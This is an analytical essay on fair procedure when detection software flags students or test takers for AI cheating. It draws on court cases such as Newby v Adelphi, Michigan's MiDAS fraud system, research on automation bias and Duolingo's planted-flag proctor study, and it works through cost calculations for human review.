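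The burden of proof determines who loses if the evidence is inconclusive. The institution should carry this burden because it makes the accusation, holds the recording and chose the software. An honest student often cannot prove that she did not use AI. If she wrote the essay in one sitting, she may have no earlier drafts, so their absence is only weak evidence against her.

An institution can shift the burden of proof to the candidate without announcing it. LSAC decides a case without a hearing if the candidate does not reply in writing. This rule keeps cases moving, but a missed email is almost no evidence of cheating. A person still has to read the file and decide whether it would prove the charge without counting the candidate's silence.

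Hearings also have drawbacks. They take time, and a confident liar may make a better impression than an honest candidate who is terrified. American constitutional law has a way of weighing such costs. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the US Supreme Court considered whether the government could stop a man's disability benefits before giving him an oral hearing. It looked at three factors:

- the private interest that the decision affects;
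- the risk of a wrong decision under the existing procedure, and how much an additional safeguard would probably reduce it;
- the government's interest, including the money and staff time the safeguard would take.

This test is a legal version of the earlier weighing of errors. An additional safeguard is worthwhile if the harm of an error, multiplied by the reduction in its probability, exceeds the burden of the safeguard. Suppose a false finding does 100 units of harm, and an oral hearing imposes a burden of 3 units and cuts the chance of a false finding from 10% to 4%. The hearing prevents 6 units of expected harm, so it is worth holding. If the penalty is a short course that does an honest student only 5 units of harm, the same hearing prevents 0.3 units and is not worth holding. Judges do not calculate like this, and a federal appeals court has called the test "broadly framed" (*Cahoo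 v. SAS Institute, Inc*, published by FindLaw). The test does not always favour the individual, since the government won in *Mathews* itself.

The *Mathews* test applies to American government bodies, including public universities. FIRE, a group that campaigns for students' rights, describes a ruling that recognised public university students' constitutional interests in staying enrolled and in their reputations. The test does not cover private universities and testing organisations, which have to follow contracts, their own rules and state law. For instance, the law firm LCW notes in *Federal Court Upholds University's Disciplinary Process in AI Misconduct Case* that California requires "fair procedure" at private schools. *Mathews* has no legal force outside the United States, though any institution can ask the same questions.

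### Someone who can give reasons

When an institution finds someone guilty of misconduct, it condemns them, and whoever does this on its behalf should be able to explain why, listen to a reply and withdraw the charge if it was mistaken. Nobody can question a score in this way. On this argument, a person has to adopt the conclusion as their own, which takes more than signing off the flag.

A judgment should be open to question as well as accurate. If a lecturer has to defend her impression that an essay "doesn't sound like" a student, someone can ask what she compared it with, and may discover that she had read only one other piece by the student. A score that no one has to defend offers no such opportunity, although an institution can at least make the person who chose the cut-off answer for it. Critics can fairly reply that human reasons are often no better. The lecturer may be unable to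 explain her impression further, and a published rule with a fixed cut-off can be easier to understand than a panel's collective impression.

The decision-maker also has to know how sure to be before finding misconduct. American courts use three main standards of proof: "preponderance of the evidence", which means more likely than not; "clear and convincing evidence"; and "beyond reasonable doubt". Each sets a different balance between false findings and missed cheats. By the earlier formula, the lowest standard suits only decisions where a false finding is no worse than a missed cheat. The other two have no official numerical thresholds, but they imply that a false finding is worse.

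Even so, universities often use the lowest standard of proof. Under a policy Minneapolis College (2026) adopted in June, teaching staff decide by a preponderance of evidence whether a student broke the rules, and the student can appeal to the dean. This standard may be reasonable for a minor penalty. But if a wrongful finding is 20 times as bad as a missed violation, a panel should be 95% sure before finding misconduct, and under this standard a panel that is only 60% sure must find against the student.

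Even if most of a university's cases are much stronger than the minimum standard requires, a few weak ones can produce most of its false findings. Suppose it makes 100 findings, 90 with a 97% probability of guilt and ten with a 60% probability. About 2.7 of the strong cases and four of the weak ones will be wrong. A cut-off of 95% would avoid those four false findings and miss six cheats, which is a very good trade-off if a false finding is 20 times as bad as a missed cheat. The university could keep "more likely than not" for a workshop or a conversation and require much stronger evidence before it suspends anyone.

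### What counts as corroboration

Many institutions also limit the use of detector results as evidence. GradPilot's *AI Cheating Lawsuits Tracker* (2026) quotes Michigan State University's guidance that detector results "should never serve as the sole basis" for a finding. Vanderbilt, Yale and Johns Hopkins go further and forbid lecturers to use detectors as evidence against students, according to *Skolan sade att jag AI-fuskade*, a report by the Swedish business site Dagens PS that relays The Times.

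A sole-evidence rule protects candidates only if the corroborating evidence could have come out differently. A second detector, for example, might flag 80% of the 160 cheats among the 258 flagged candidates and, because it reacts to similar features, half of the 98 honest ones. Of the candidates flagged twice, 128 would be cheats and 49 honest, so the probability of cheating would rise only from 62% to 72%.

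Suppose the institution instead checks document histories and finds that 70% of the flagged cheats pasted in their text all at once, as did 7% of the flagged honest candidates, who had written theirs in another program. That leaves 112 cheats and about seven honest candidates, so the probability that one of them cheated is now 94%, still slightly below the cut-off at a cost ratio of 20. These percentages are invented, and a university would have to measure its own, but the difference between the two checks is realistic.

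Other useful corroboration includes nonexistent references, a recording of the candidate reading from a second screen, and a student's inability to explain a central argument of her own essay in an interview. None of this is conclusive. For example, students copy faulty references from one another, and some freeze when a panel questions them months later.

Similarity to a language model's answer to the same question is even weaker evidence. Correct answers to an economics question will have a lot in common whoever wrote them, so the comparison means little unless the suspect's answer resembles the model's more closely than other students' honest answers do. GradPilot describes a pending suit against the University of Michigan in which a student alleges that her instructor gave the student's outline to an AI system and then treated the similarity between its output and her work as proof. If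 she is right, this method would have produced a resemblance for almost any student.

Requiring evidence beyond a flag can become a formality, because a reviewer who has seen the flag can usually find an odd phrase to support it. Institutions can make this less likely by stating in advance which evidence counts and how often it appears in honest work. The requirement also stops an institution from acting on a very accurate score alone, but that drawback seems acceptable while so few institutions have measured how often their systems flag their own honest candidates.

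### Two universities in court

Two American decisions, published five days apart, show how courts treat such cases. Judge Randy Sue Marber of the New York Supreme Court, Nassau County, which is a trial court despite its name, decided *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* on 28 January 2026.

Orion Newby, who is autistic, started at Adelphi, a private university, in August 2024 and joined its support programme for students with autism and similar conditions. In November he submitted an essay for a history course after working with a tutor from the programme. His professor, Micah Oelze, gave it a zero and reported him for using AI. The report cited a 100% score from Turnitin's detector. Oelze wrote that Newby had admitted using Grammarly but denied that AI had produced the essay. Newby objected in writing the same day and included results his parents had obtained from two other detectors, both showing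 a 0% chance of AI writing.

On 3 December Michael Lacombe, the academic integrity officer, told Newby that Oelze had found him responsible and that he must attend a plagiarism workshop or face a hold on his registration. The next day Oelze emailed Newby that he had thought Lacombe's team would make its own decision, but that its system seemed to treat students as responsible unless they objected again. He advised Newby to object again. Newby appealed, and Lacombe rejected the appeal on 7 December, saying that a group of faculty had reviewed the report and found the evidence sufficient.

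New York courts give private universities a lot of freedom in disciplinary matters, asking only whether the university acted arbitrarily or failed to comply substantially with its own rules. Judge Marber held that Adelphi's decision failed even this limited review. The email at least undermined the accusation on which everything else depended. Adelphi had not given Newby the chance to consult an adviser of his choice, which its code of conduct promised. The code also required a meaningful hearing and a preponderance of the evidence, but Lacombe had not considered the two contrary detector results. He both issued the decision and decided the appeal, so the right to appeal meant little. Marber annulled the finding and ordered Adelphi to clear Newby's record.

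Oelze's email can be read in more than one way, and it does not clearly say that he had changed his mind about the essay. It is better evidence that nobody had accepted responsibility for the finding, since Oelze believed the integrity office would decide and the office recorded that he had decided. An accusation and then a penalty followed the score without anyone clearly concluding that Newby had cheated.

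The judge did not rule on how accurate Turnitin's detector is or on who wrote the essay, although CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins* reported that the court had found Newby did not use AI to cheat. She criticized Adelphi for ignoring the detectors that cleared him, but she did not endorse those detectors. A 0% result from a detector that often misses AI writing would be weak evidence of innocence.

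Coverage up to August 2026 mentions no appeal by Adelphi. Dagens PS reports that Newby was back at the university with a clean record by then, and that his family had spent more than $100,000 on the case. Few students could afford to spend that much contesting a decision. The original penalty was a workshop, but Newsday reports that a second offence could have led to suspension or expulsion.

On 2 February, the Minnesota Court of Appeals upheld a much heavier penalty, the University of Minnesota's expulsion of Haishan Yang, a doctoral student in health economics (Brown, 2026, *U of M expulsion over alleged AI cheating upheld on appeal*). Yang had taken an exam in August 2024 that allowed course materials but no AI tools. The four faculty members who graded it suspected AI use, and one of them put the questions to an AI program and thought its answers were comparable to Yang's.

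Yang sent a 35-page denial and chose a formal hearing, where an advocate represented him and both sides presented exhibits and cross-examined witnesses. The panel concluded unanimously that he had more likely than not used AI. It pointed to irrelevant sources, missing citations, repeated excuses and inconsistencies in his testimony, and trusted the graders' ability to recognise AI writing. It did not rely on AI-detection evidence, although the university had submitted an AI-probability score over his objection. The appeal court found that substantial evidence supported the panel and that Yang had received months of notice and a full hearing. A federal judge had already dismissed his claims against university employees in October 2025.

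Minnesota's procedure was far better than Adelphi's, but its finding was still open to doubt. Nobody seems to have measured how often those graders mistake human writing for AI, and the standard the panel applied allowed it to expel Yang if it was only slightly more than 50% sure he had cheated. The court had to decide only whether the evidence could reasonably support the panel's conclusion, not whether he had cheated.

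The outcome of a lawsuit does not show whether the detector's flag or the university's suspicion was correct. GradPilot, which sells help with application essays and has an interest in the subject, lists six American lawsuits over alleged AI cheating, with one win for a student, two for institutions and three undecided. It reports that no court has yet ruled a detector unlawful in itself.

### The case for automated verdicts

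Adelphi's failures were human ones, which suggests that human review may not improve on an automated verdict. Software with a fixed cut-off treats identical sessions identically, whereas Duolingo's proctors upheld some planted flags and rejected others. Software can also decide in seconds, soon enough for a candidate to take a retest before a deadline. Grudges against students who argue in class don't affect its verdicts, although a detector can still be biased against some styles of writing. Its errors are easier to measure, because developers can run it on thousands of sessions known to be honest, while testing a panel that way would take years. If human review is slow and inconsistent, it might only add cost.

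Michigan unintentionally tested this argument on a large scale. Between October 2013 and August 2015, its unemployment agency used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to identify fraudulent benefit claims. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, the software raised a flag, sent a questionnaire, used a logic tree to decide the case and then collected the money.

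MiDAS compared claims with the income employers reported each quarter, which it spread evenly over the weeks. Suppose a woman earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, loses her job and truthfully reports no income for the other eight. MiDAS would assign her $500 for every week, so her reports for those eight weeks would look false. The software then gave claimants ten days to answer a multiple-choice questionnaire, and certain answers or a failure to respond led to a fraud finding. According to Justia's summary of *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), many questionnaires went to online accounts that people no longer used, and most claimants learned of the finding only after the appeal deadline had passed.

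The state later reviewed these cases. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final results for 62,784 penalties that nobody had appealed:

| How the agency decided | Cases reviewed | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---:|---:|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer flag, then referral to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

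Many accounts instead give an error rate of 93%. That figure comes from an earlier stage, when the state had reviewed 22,427 of about 53,600 cases (Associated Press, 2017). Both figures measure the share of fraud findings that the state reversed, not the share of all honest claimants that the system accused.

The reversal rate was about half as high when an investigator took part, which supports human involvement. But the comparison was not an experiment, so the cases that went to investigators may have differed from the others from the start. The agency was also reviewing its own work. A reversal does not always mean that the claimant had done nothing wrong. The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not meant to commit fraud. Universities face the same distinction when a student breaks a rule by mistake.

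The 44% is also a reason for caution about human review. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) explains why the agency reversed 6,872 findings in cases with some staff involvement. In 72% of them, the original decision relied on wages averaged over a quarter, a practice that the US Department of Labor later disallowed. The staff had used the same faulty figures as the software, so they provided little independent checking. In another 15%, the agency reached the claimant and obtained new information, which a hearing is meant to bring out before a decision is made.

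MiDAS's consistency, speed and freedom from prejudice did not protect Michigan's claimants. The system applied the same wrong assumption to thousands of people and imposed penalties long before anyone corrected them. The University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) reports that those affected waited nearly nine years for a $20 million settlement. When claimants sued for unequal treatment, the federal appeals court dismissed that claim because they had not alleged that officials deliberately singled them out.

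The same court allowed their due process claim to proceed in 2019, reasoning that it made no difference whether a computer or an official had cut off someone's benefits without a hearing. Four years later it ruled for the last two officials in the case. By then it was clear that the four remaining claimants had received notices and a chance to appeal before the state took any money. The court did not decide whether the questionnaires and notices were constitutional.

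A defender of automated verdicts can fairly say that MiDAS was a bad system and that a well-tested one would do better. Gilman (2026) discusses MiDAS alongside the Dutch child benefit scandal and Australia's Robodebt scheme, but a list of scandals cannot show how often automated decisions are correct. The system's consistency would even have been an advantage if someone had checked its decisions early, because one correction to the averaging rule would have fixed thousands of cases. According to the agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017), trained staff have made every fraud determination since August 2015 and contacted the claimant or employer when they needed more information.

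An automated response is easiest to defend when the software detects the forbidden thing itself and the consequence is mild. The TOEFL software meets the first condition when it ends a session because it detects a screen-sharing program. If ETS offered everyone affected a free retest and had a person review any objection, it would keep most of the speed of automation without accusing anyone of cheating. Software that cancels a result because of an essay's AI-detection score meets neither condition, since the score does not establish who wrote the text and the candidate may lose a university place before anyone asks for her account.

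## How well human reviewers catch a system's mistakes

Michigan's fraud investigators used the same averaged wages as the software, so they often repeated its mistakes. The earlier calculation of the review range assumed that a reviewer always discovers the truth, so it left out such failures. A realistic calculation must include both the share of correct flags that reviewers uphold and the share of wrong flags they uphold. The best evidence on exams comes from a single testing company. With error rates like those the company measured, an institution may do less harm by ignoring its flags than by sending them all to a reviewer.

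### Review as a second test

A review works like a second test. Its likelihood ratio is the share of correct flags the reviewer upholds divided by the share of wrong flags they uphold. If a reviewer upholds 90% of both, the ratio is 1, and a candidate whose flag is upheld is no more likely to have cheated than before the review. If the reviewer upholds 90% of correct flags but only 10% of wrong ones, the ratio is 9, and an upheld flag raises the probability that a flagged candidate in the invented cohort cheated from 62% to 94%.

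To reach a ratio like that, reviewers usually need evidence that the software did not use. Suppose the software flags Marta's typing rhythm. A proctor who replays the keystrokes and agrees that they look odd has only repeated the software's measurement, less precisely. A proctor who searches the video for a phone or a second screen is gathering separate evidence, and finding neither counts in Marta's favour. Coghlan and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that if an institution buys software because it detects things in images that a careful observer would miss, an observer who looks at the same images cannot confirm those detections and has to trust the software.

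The reviewer also has to judge that evidence independently. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, cite an experiment in which showing people a model's prediction anchored their judgement to it. An institution could avoid this by mixing flagged and unflagged sessions and having proctors record what they see before they learn which sessions were flagged. That takes more staff time, but agreement between the proctor and the software would then be some evidence that the software was right.

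Research on other kinds of decisions suggests that adding a person does not automatically help. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks that required a decision. Combinations tended to do better than either alone when the people were more accurate than the AI on their own. The experiments covered very different tasks, so the average cannot predict how a proctoring team will perform, but the findings are a reason to give reviewers the questions they can answer better than the software.

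### Why reviewers accept wrong flags

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two errors that automation bias causes: people overlook problems that a system fails to flag, and they act on its wrong advice. An exam proctor might watch an unflagged session less carefully and miss cheating, or uphold a flag against an honest candidate because the software raised it.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The suggestions were correct for the first ten mammograms, to build trust, and wrong for 12 of the other 40. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. According to the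 review, the researchers simulated the AI system, so the figures may not apply to a real one.

Wrong advice did much less damage in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography study. It lowered accuracy by 4.8 percentage points overall and by 9.6 among students, while correct advice raised overall accuracy by 13.4 points. The participants gave a diagnosis before seeing any AI feedback, which may explain part of the difference, although the task and the readers differed too. Exam reviewers could also record their own judgment before seeing the system's, with little extra effort.

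The design of the review form can also influence the result. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Some participants only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect, while others also had to enter the right one. Those who had to enter corrections let more errors through but rejected fewer correct figures, and overall accuracy hardly changed. For a falsely accused candidate, the balance between the two errors matters more than overall accuracy. If a proctor must write a justification to reject a flag but can uphold one with a click, the form favours upholding flags. Requiring a written reason for either decision would remove that imbalance.

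Beck and colleagues also found that participants who liked AI accepted more of its errors, and that offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference. Participants caught 82% of misspelled or invented numbers, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the task's rules to recognise. Motivation cannot make up for missing knowledge, so a proctor who does not know which innocent habits produce a high typing score cannot recognise them in a recording.

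Experiments like this may exaggerate automation bias among professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. All four that did not find it tested experts on tasks from their own field. Three of the nine used similar conditions and found much weaker evidence of the bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy with members of the public on a target identification task. The cadets' trust in algorithmic advice was better calibrated, but the researchers could not prove that training was the reason.

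Professionals can also miss a system's mistakes. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study with mostly nurses, participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations, although they reported trusting them less than correct ones. Reviewers can also trust a system too little. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found cases where clinicians dismissed alerts or lost trust in a system after seeing it fail, even when it was performing as well as expected. An exam reviewer who did the same might clear cheats whom the software had rightly flagged.

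Confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that fits what one already believes, needs a different remedy from automation bias, which leads reviewers to check too little. A reviewer with confirmation bias may study a recording for an hour and notice only what supports the flag. Nearly every candidate pauses, looks away or shifts in their chair at some point, so a proctor looking for signs of copying will find some, and spending more time will only turn up more of them. It would help more to compare the flagged part of the session with other parts, since a candidate who glances left throughout the test was probably not reading an answer there during one question.

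### When one kind of case is rare

Reviewers' error rates also depend on the mix of cases they see, which researchers call the prevalence effect. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 57 students judged whether white blood cells in images were cancerous. The experimenters told the students in advance what share to expect. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, students missed 51% of them. When 90% were cancerous, students wrongly classed more than half of the healthy cells as cancerous.

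When nine out of ten flags are right, honest candidates are rare in the review queue. A proctor who has upheld flag after flag may therefore uphold a wrong one too, so more accurate software could make its remaining mistakes harder to catch. If a proctor instead reviews every session and only 2% of candidates cheat, the cheats are rare and are the ones likely to go unnoticed.

Adding reviewers does not always solve this. In the two most lopsided conditions, Epping and colleagues found that a majority vote of up to seven students made the rare cells more likely to be misclassified. A majority vote magnifies an error that most voters make. If three proctors each independently have a 29% chance of upholding a wrong flag, a majority vote lowers the chance to 20%, but if each has a 60% chance, a majority vote raises it to 65%.

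Pesenti and colleagues found the opposite pattern. They showed 226 people 150 images of galaxies that a model had deferred to human judgement, and asked them to identify which were smooth. Participants became less accurate at classifying smooth galaxies as these became more common, getting 79% of them right when 10% of the images were smooth, 72% when half were, and 62% when 90% were. Further analysis suggested that long runs of the same answer made people doubt themselves and switch, as students do when a multiple-choice test seems to have too many Bs in a row.

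The two results may be compatible, because only the students sorting cells knew the mix. A proctor who knows that most flags are right might uphold too many, while one who expects half to be wrong might clear a cheat after a long run of upheld flags. Neither study used exam reviewers, so this is only a plausible reading. Both still suggest that an institution should measure its reviewers' error rates again whenever it changes the cut-off for flags, because that changes the mix of cases.

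Epping and colleagues also tested a remedy on a medical image-labelling platform where 20% of the unlabelled images showed cancerous cells. Participants missed fewer of those images when half of the images they received feedback on showed cancerous cells than when only 20% did. An examining body could give proctors regular practice on equal numbers of sessions known to be honest and dishonest, and tell them afterwards which were which.

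### Duolingo's planted flags

The fake-flag experiment by Belzak and colleagues tested proctors on their actual job. For each of its two studies, the researchers randomly selected 170 sessions of the Duolingo English Test in which the software had raised no copying flag and proctors had found no misconduct. They left out sessions that had gone to a second reviewer as borderline. They then attached the fake flags and put the sessions into the proctors' normal queue. This could not affect the test takers' certified results.

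The first study ran from 30 January to 13 February 2025, when the guidelines told proctors to check the video for irregular typing, unusual body movements and irregular eye movements. On 28 March Duolingo removed irregular typing from the list and added the presence of an external resource, such as notes or another device. It also told proctors not to uphold a flag if they saw no suspicious behaviour. The second study ran from 15 to 31 July and used different sessions so that proctors would not recognise any.

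| Flags rejected by proctors | Original guidelines | Revised guidelines |
|---|---:|---:|
| All fake flags | 50% | 71% |
| Fake flags, Western test takers | 68% | 87% |
| Fake flags, Chinese test takers | 18% | 71% |
| Fake flags, Indian test takers | 40% | 58% |
| Genuine flags | 9% | 13% |

The rise from 50% to 71% is unlikely to be due to chance (p = .001). The change in the guidelines also fits the idea of review as a second test. Under the old list, proctors could cite irregular typing, which was what the software had flagged. The new list directed them to evidence that only the video could provide.

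The new guidelines may also have led proctors to clear more cheats, because proctors rejected more genuine flags too. If every genuine flag they rejected belonged to a cheat, the guidelines would save about 21 of the 98 wrongly flagged candidates in the invented cohort from a false finding and let about six more of the 160 flagged cheats go free. That would be worthwhile if a false finding does more than about 0.3 times as much harm as a missed cheat. But nobody knows which genuine flags were right, so some of the additional rejections may have been correct.

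Under the original guidelines, proctors upheld 82% of the fake flags against Chinese test takers and 32% of those against Western ones (Americans, Canadians and French people). If three proctors had voted independently at the 82% rate, the majority would have upheld 91% of the flags. The improvement for Chinese test takers is statistically strong (p = .001), but the increases for Western and Indian test takers could be due to chance (p = .104 and p = .303). The paper's discussion section nevertheless calls the Western increase significant.

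These groups were small. The first study had 25 Western, 28 Chinese and 15 Indian test takers, and the second had 30, 17 and 19. In the second study the remaining gap between Chinese and Western test takers was not significant, but with only 17 Chinese test takers the study could easily have missed a real difference. The gap between Indian and Western test takers was significant (p = .029).

All three researchers worked for Duolingo, which has an interest in showing that its review process works, but they published the unflattering result that proctors upheld half of the fake flags in the first study. A more serious limitation is that the two studies took place five months apart, and Duolingo did not randomly assign proctors to the old or new guidelines. Changes in training, staff or the test itself could explain part of the improvement.

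*Evaluating Fairness in AI-Assisted Remote Proctoring* (Belzak, Burstein and von Davier, 2025) examined whether proctors' and test takers' backgrounds affected proctors' ordinary decisions. Gender and age did not appear to matter, but nationality did. Proctors were generally less likely to find rule violations among test takers of similar nationality to their own than among others. This could explain some of the differences in the fake-flag experiment, since about 70% of the proctors were in the Americas and Europe and only 13% were in Asia.

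Removing the software would not necessarily make these decisions fairer. The nationality study found some signs that proctors favoured their own group less with an AI signal than without one, though the researchers want more evidence. Large differences can remain even when every candidate has the same signal, as the fake flags show. An institution therefore has to check the final decisions for each group of candidates as well as the flags.

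Agreement among proctors cannot replace such checks. Duolingo reports in a blog post that its proctors' decisions became more consistent over time, partly because of automated tools, and that about 90% of proctors agreed with its plagiarism detector when it identified plagiarism. These results are encouraging if the detector is usually right, but proctors who accepted everything it flagged would agree with it, and with one another, even more often.

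### Whether real false flags are harder to reject

The planted flags were probably easier to reject than real mistakes. Belzak and colleagues chose sessions that proctors had already cleared, and left out the borderline ones. The software also rated the typing in these sessions as ordinary, with an average estimated probability of copying of about 0.2%. In real use, a false flag falls on someone whose typing does resemble copying. Such a person may stare at the wall while planning a sentence and then type it in one burst, so the proctor sees both odd eye movements and odd typing.

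Some real false flags may be easier to reject, for instance if the video shows a bandaged hand. A few of the cleared test takers may also have copied without anyone noticing, in which case proctors were right to uphold those flags. But the scores were so low that undetected copying could hardly explain why proctors upheld 29% of the fake flags, let alone 50%.

The genuine flags allow a rough check on whether proctors reject the software's mistakes as often as they reject fake flags. Under the revised guidelines, proctors rejected 13% of genuine flags. If they had rejected 71% of the wrong ones, as they did with the fake flags, at most 18% of genuine flags (13 ÷ 71) could have been wrong. The rates under the original guidelines, 9% and 50%, give the same limit. With the invented cohort's error rates, wrong flags would be that rare only if at least one candidate in 20 copied. If copying is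 less common than that at Duolingo, and its software has similar error rates, proctors must reject the software's mistakes less often than fake flags.

A testing organisation could measure how well its reviewers catch mistakes by asking volunteers to compose answers honestly during mock tests and keeping only the sessions that its software wrongly flags. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it would need about 10,000 honest sessions to collect 100 of them. Lowering the cut-off would be cheaper and produce near misses, which would be more realistic than flags on ordinary sessions.

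### Recognising machine-written text

A lecturer who reviews a flagged essay has no video, and many judge by whether the prose sounds machine-written. Most people are bad at this. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites six experiments in which 4,600 participants distinguished human from machine-written self-presentations with 50% to 52% accuracy, which is close to chance. In another study, training raised accuracy to only about 55%, and the text came from GPT-3, a much older model than the ones students use now.

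If a reviewer is right about 55% of human texts and 55% of machine texts, the likelihood ratio is 55 ÷ 45, or 1.2. When such a reviewer upholds a flag in the invented cohort, the probability that the candidate cheated rises only from 62% to 67%, so the human judgement adds little to the evidence from the score.

*Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) reviewed 30 studies of how well people recognise various kinds of AI content. In 17 of them, with 2,285 participants, the researchers doubted that people did better than chance, while a group of smaller studies with 336 participants reported accuracy between 54% and 78%. UC San Diego's *ChatGPT Tricks Teachers* describes an early experiment in which high school teachers identified ChatGPT's essay in about 70% of pairs and students did so in 62%. Confidence did not predict accuracy, so a panel should not give extra weight to a teacher who is certain.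 A lecturer with a flagged essay also has to judge a single text, which is harder than choosing between two.

In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025), five people who often used language models for writing were highly accurate at picking out the 30 machine-written articles in sets of 60, while people without that experience did little better than chance. This shows that some people can recognise machine prose, but five people are too few to show how common the skill is.

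Feedback may help people learn to recognise AI-generated text. *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025) asked 254 Czech speakers to tell human texts from GPT-4o texts, shown in pairs. Those who were told after each pair whether they were right became better at the task and at judging their own ability. Many had started with false beliefs, such as that machine prose is stylistically rigid. Lecturers rarely get such feedback because misconduct cases seldom establish whether a student used AI, so years of marking could strengthen a false belief. A university that wants to rely on a lecturer's judgement should first test it on essays of known origin.

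A lecturer who knows the detector's result is not an independent check on it. *Measuring Human Involvement in AI-Generated Text* (2025), which proposes a detector, acknowledges that teachers depend on the detector's result when they make the final judgement.

Suspicion can also harm an applicant without any finding that she used AI. Isley and colleagues asked admissions officers how likely it was that AI had written each essay. The officers' judgments matched GPTZero's classifications for 70.4% of the essays they thought more likely human and 67.8% of those they thought more likely AI. Essays they considered very likely to be AI-written received markedly lower scores. Weaker writing may explain some of that difference, but if suspicion lowers a score, an honest applicant may lose a place without learning that anyone doubted her, and with no finding to appeal.

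### The cut-offs with a fallible reviewer

The formula for the review range can include a reviewer's mistakes. Let t be the share of flags against cheats that the reviewer upholds, and h the share of flags against honest candidates that they uphold. As before, p is the probability that the candidate cheated, r the cost of a referral, C_FP the cost of a false finding and C_FN the cost of a missed cheat. A referral then has an expected cost of:

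r + (1 − p) × h × C_FP + p × (1 − t) × C_FN

The middle term is the harm from wrong flags that the reviewer upholds, and the last is the harm from cheats whom the reviewer clears. Referral costs less than clearing the candidate at once if p is above the lower limit, and less than an immediate finding if p is below the upper limit:

lower limit = (r + h × C_FP) ÷ (h × C_FP + t × C_FN)

upper limit = ((1 − h) × C_FP − r) ÷ ((1 − h) × C_FP + (1 − t) × C_FN)

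For a perfect reviewer, t is 1 and h is 0, which gives the earlier limits. Now suppose a reviewer upholds 87% of correct flags (t = 0.87) and 29% of wrong ones (h = 0.29). These values come from Duolingo's second study but are only illustrative, since nobody knows which of its genuine flags were correct. With weights of 100 for a false finding, 10 for a missed cheat and 1 for a referral, the range for referral shrinks from 0.10–0.99 to about 0.80–0.97. An average flagged candidate in the invented cohort, at 62%, now falls well below that range.

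The table covers the 258 flagged candidates, all checked by this reviewer. It leaves out the 40 cheats the software missed. Including them would add 400 units to every total.

| What the institution does with the flags | False findings | Flagged cheats cleared | Reviews | Total cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ignores all of them | 0 | 160 | 0 | 1,600 |
| Has one reviewer examine all of them | 28 | 21 | 258 | about 3,300 |
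| Makes a finding only if two independent reviewers uphold the flag | 8 | 39 | 426 | about 1,640 |
| Reviews only the very high scores | 3 | 56 | 130 | about 970 |

Reviewing every flag leads to 139 correct findings and 28 false ones. The reviewer's likelihood ratio is 3 (87 ÷ 29), so when the reviewer upholds a flag, the probability of cheating is 83%. If a false finding counts as 10 times as harmful as a missed cheater, a finding requires a probability of 91%, and reviewing every flag does twice as much harm as ignoring the flags. The institution therefore finds people guilty on evidence that falls short of its own cut-off, only because a reviewer agreed with the software.

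A second reviewer helps a lot, but the policy still does only about as well as ignoring the flags. The calculation is also optimistic, because a session that misleads one proctor is likely to mislead another. Limiting review to very high scores works better. The 130 candidates with those scores have a 92% probability of having cheated, which is inside the new range, while the remaining 128 have a 31% probability and are better left alone.

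The institution can also reduce the harm from a wrong decision. Suppose an upheld flag leads to a cancelled result and a secure free retest, and this lowers the harm of a false positive from 100 units to 20. Reviewing all 258 flags then causes about 1,030 units of harm, compared with 1,600 for ignoring them, so review is worthwhile. It would still be worthwhile if the reviewer upheld half of the wrong flags, which would raise the total to about 1,450. At the original rate of 29%, review is worthwhile as long as a false positive does less than about 40 units of harm, or four times as much as a missed cheat.

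This is a strong argument for using retests when institutions don't know how good their reviewers are. It depends on the retest reliably catching cheats and on honest candidates being able to take it before any deadline.

### A loose cut-off with review or a strict one without

If reviewers can only clear flagged candidates, adding review can't increase the number of false positives at a given cut-off, because everyone found guilty after review would also have been found guilty without it. Review can create new false positives if reviewers can add accusations of their own. For example, a proctor who opens a candidate's session because of a typing flag might wrongly decide that she looked away too often, which the software had not flagged.

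Institutions may also choose a looser cut-off because they expect a person to correct the system's mistakes. The next table compares the loose and strict settings described earlier, with and without the same reviewer, for all 10,000 candidates. The loose setting flags 1% of honest candidates and 80% of cheats, and the strict one flags 0.1% of honest candidates and 60% of cheats.

| Procedure | Honest candidates condemned | Cheats caught | Total cost |
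|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Loose cut-off, automatic | 98 | 160 | 10,200 |
| Loose cut-off, then review | 28 | 139 | about 3,700 |
| Strict cut-off, automatic | 10 | 120 | about 1,780 |
| Strict cut-off, then review | 3 | 104 | about 1,370 |

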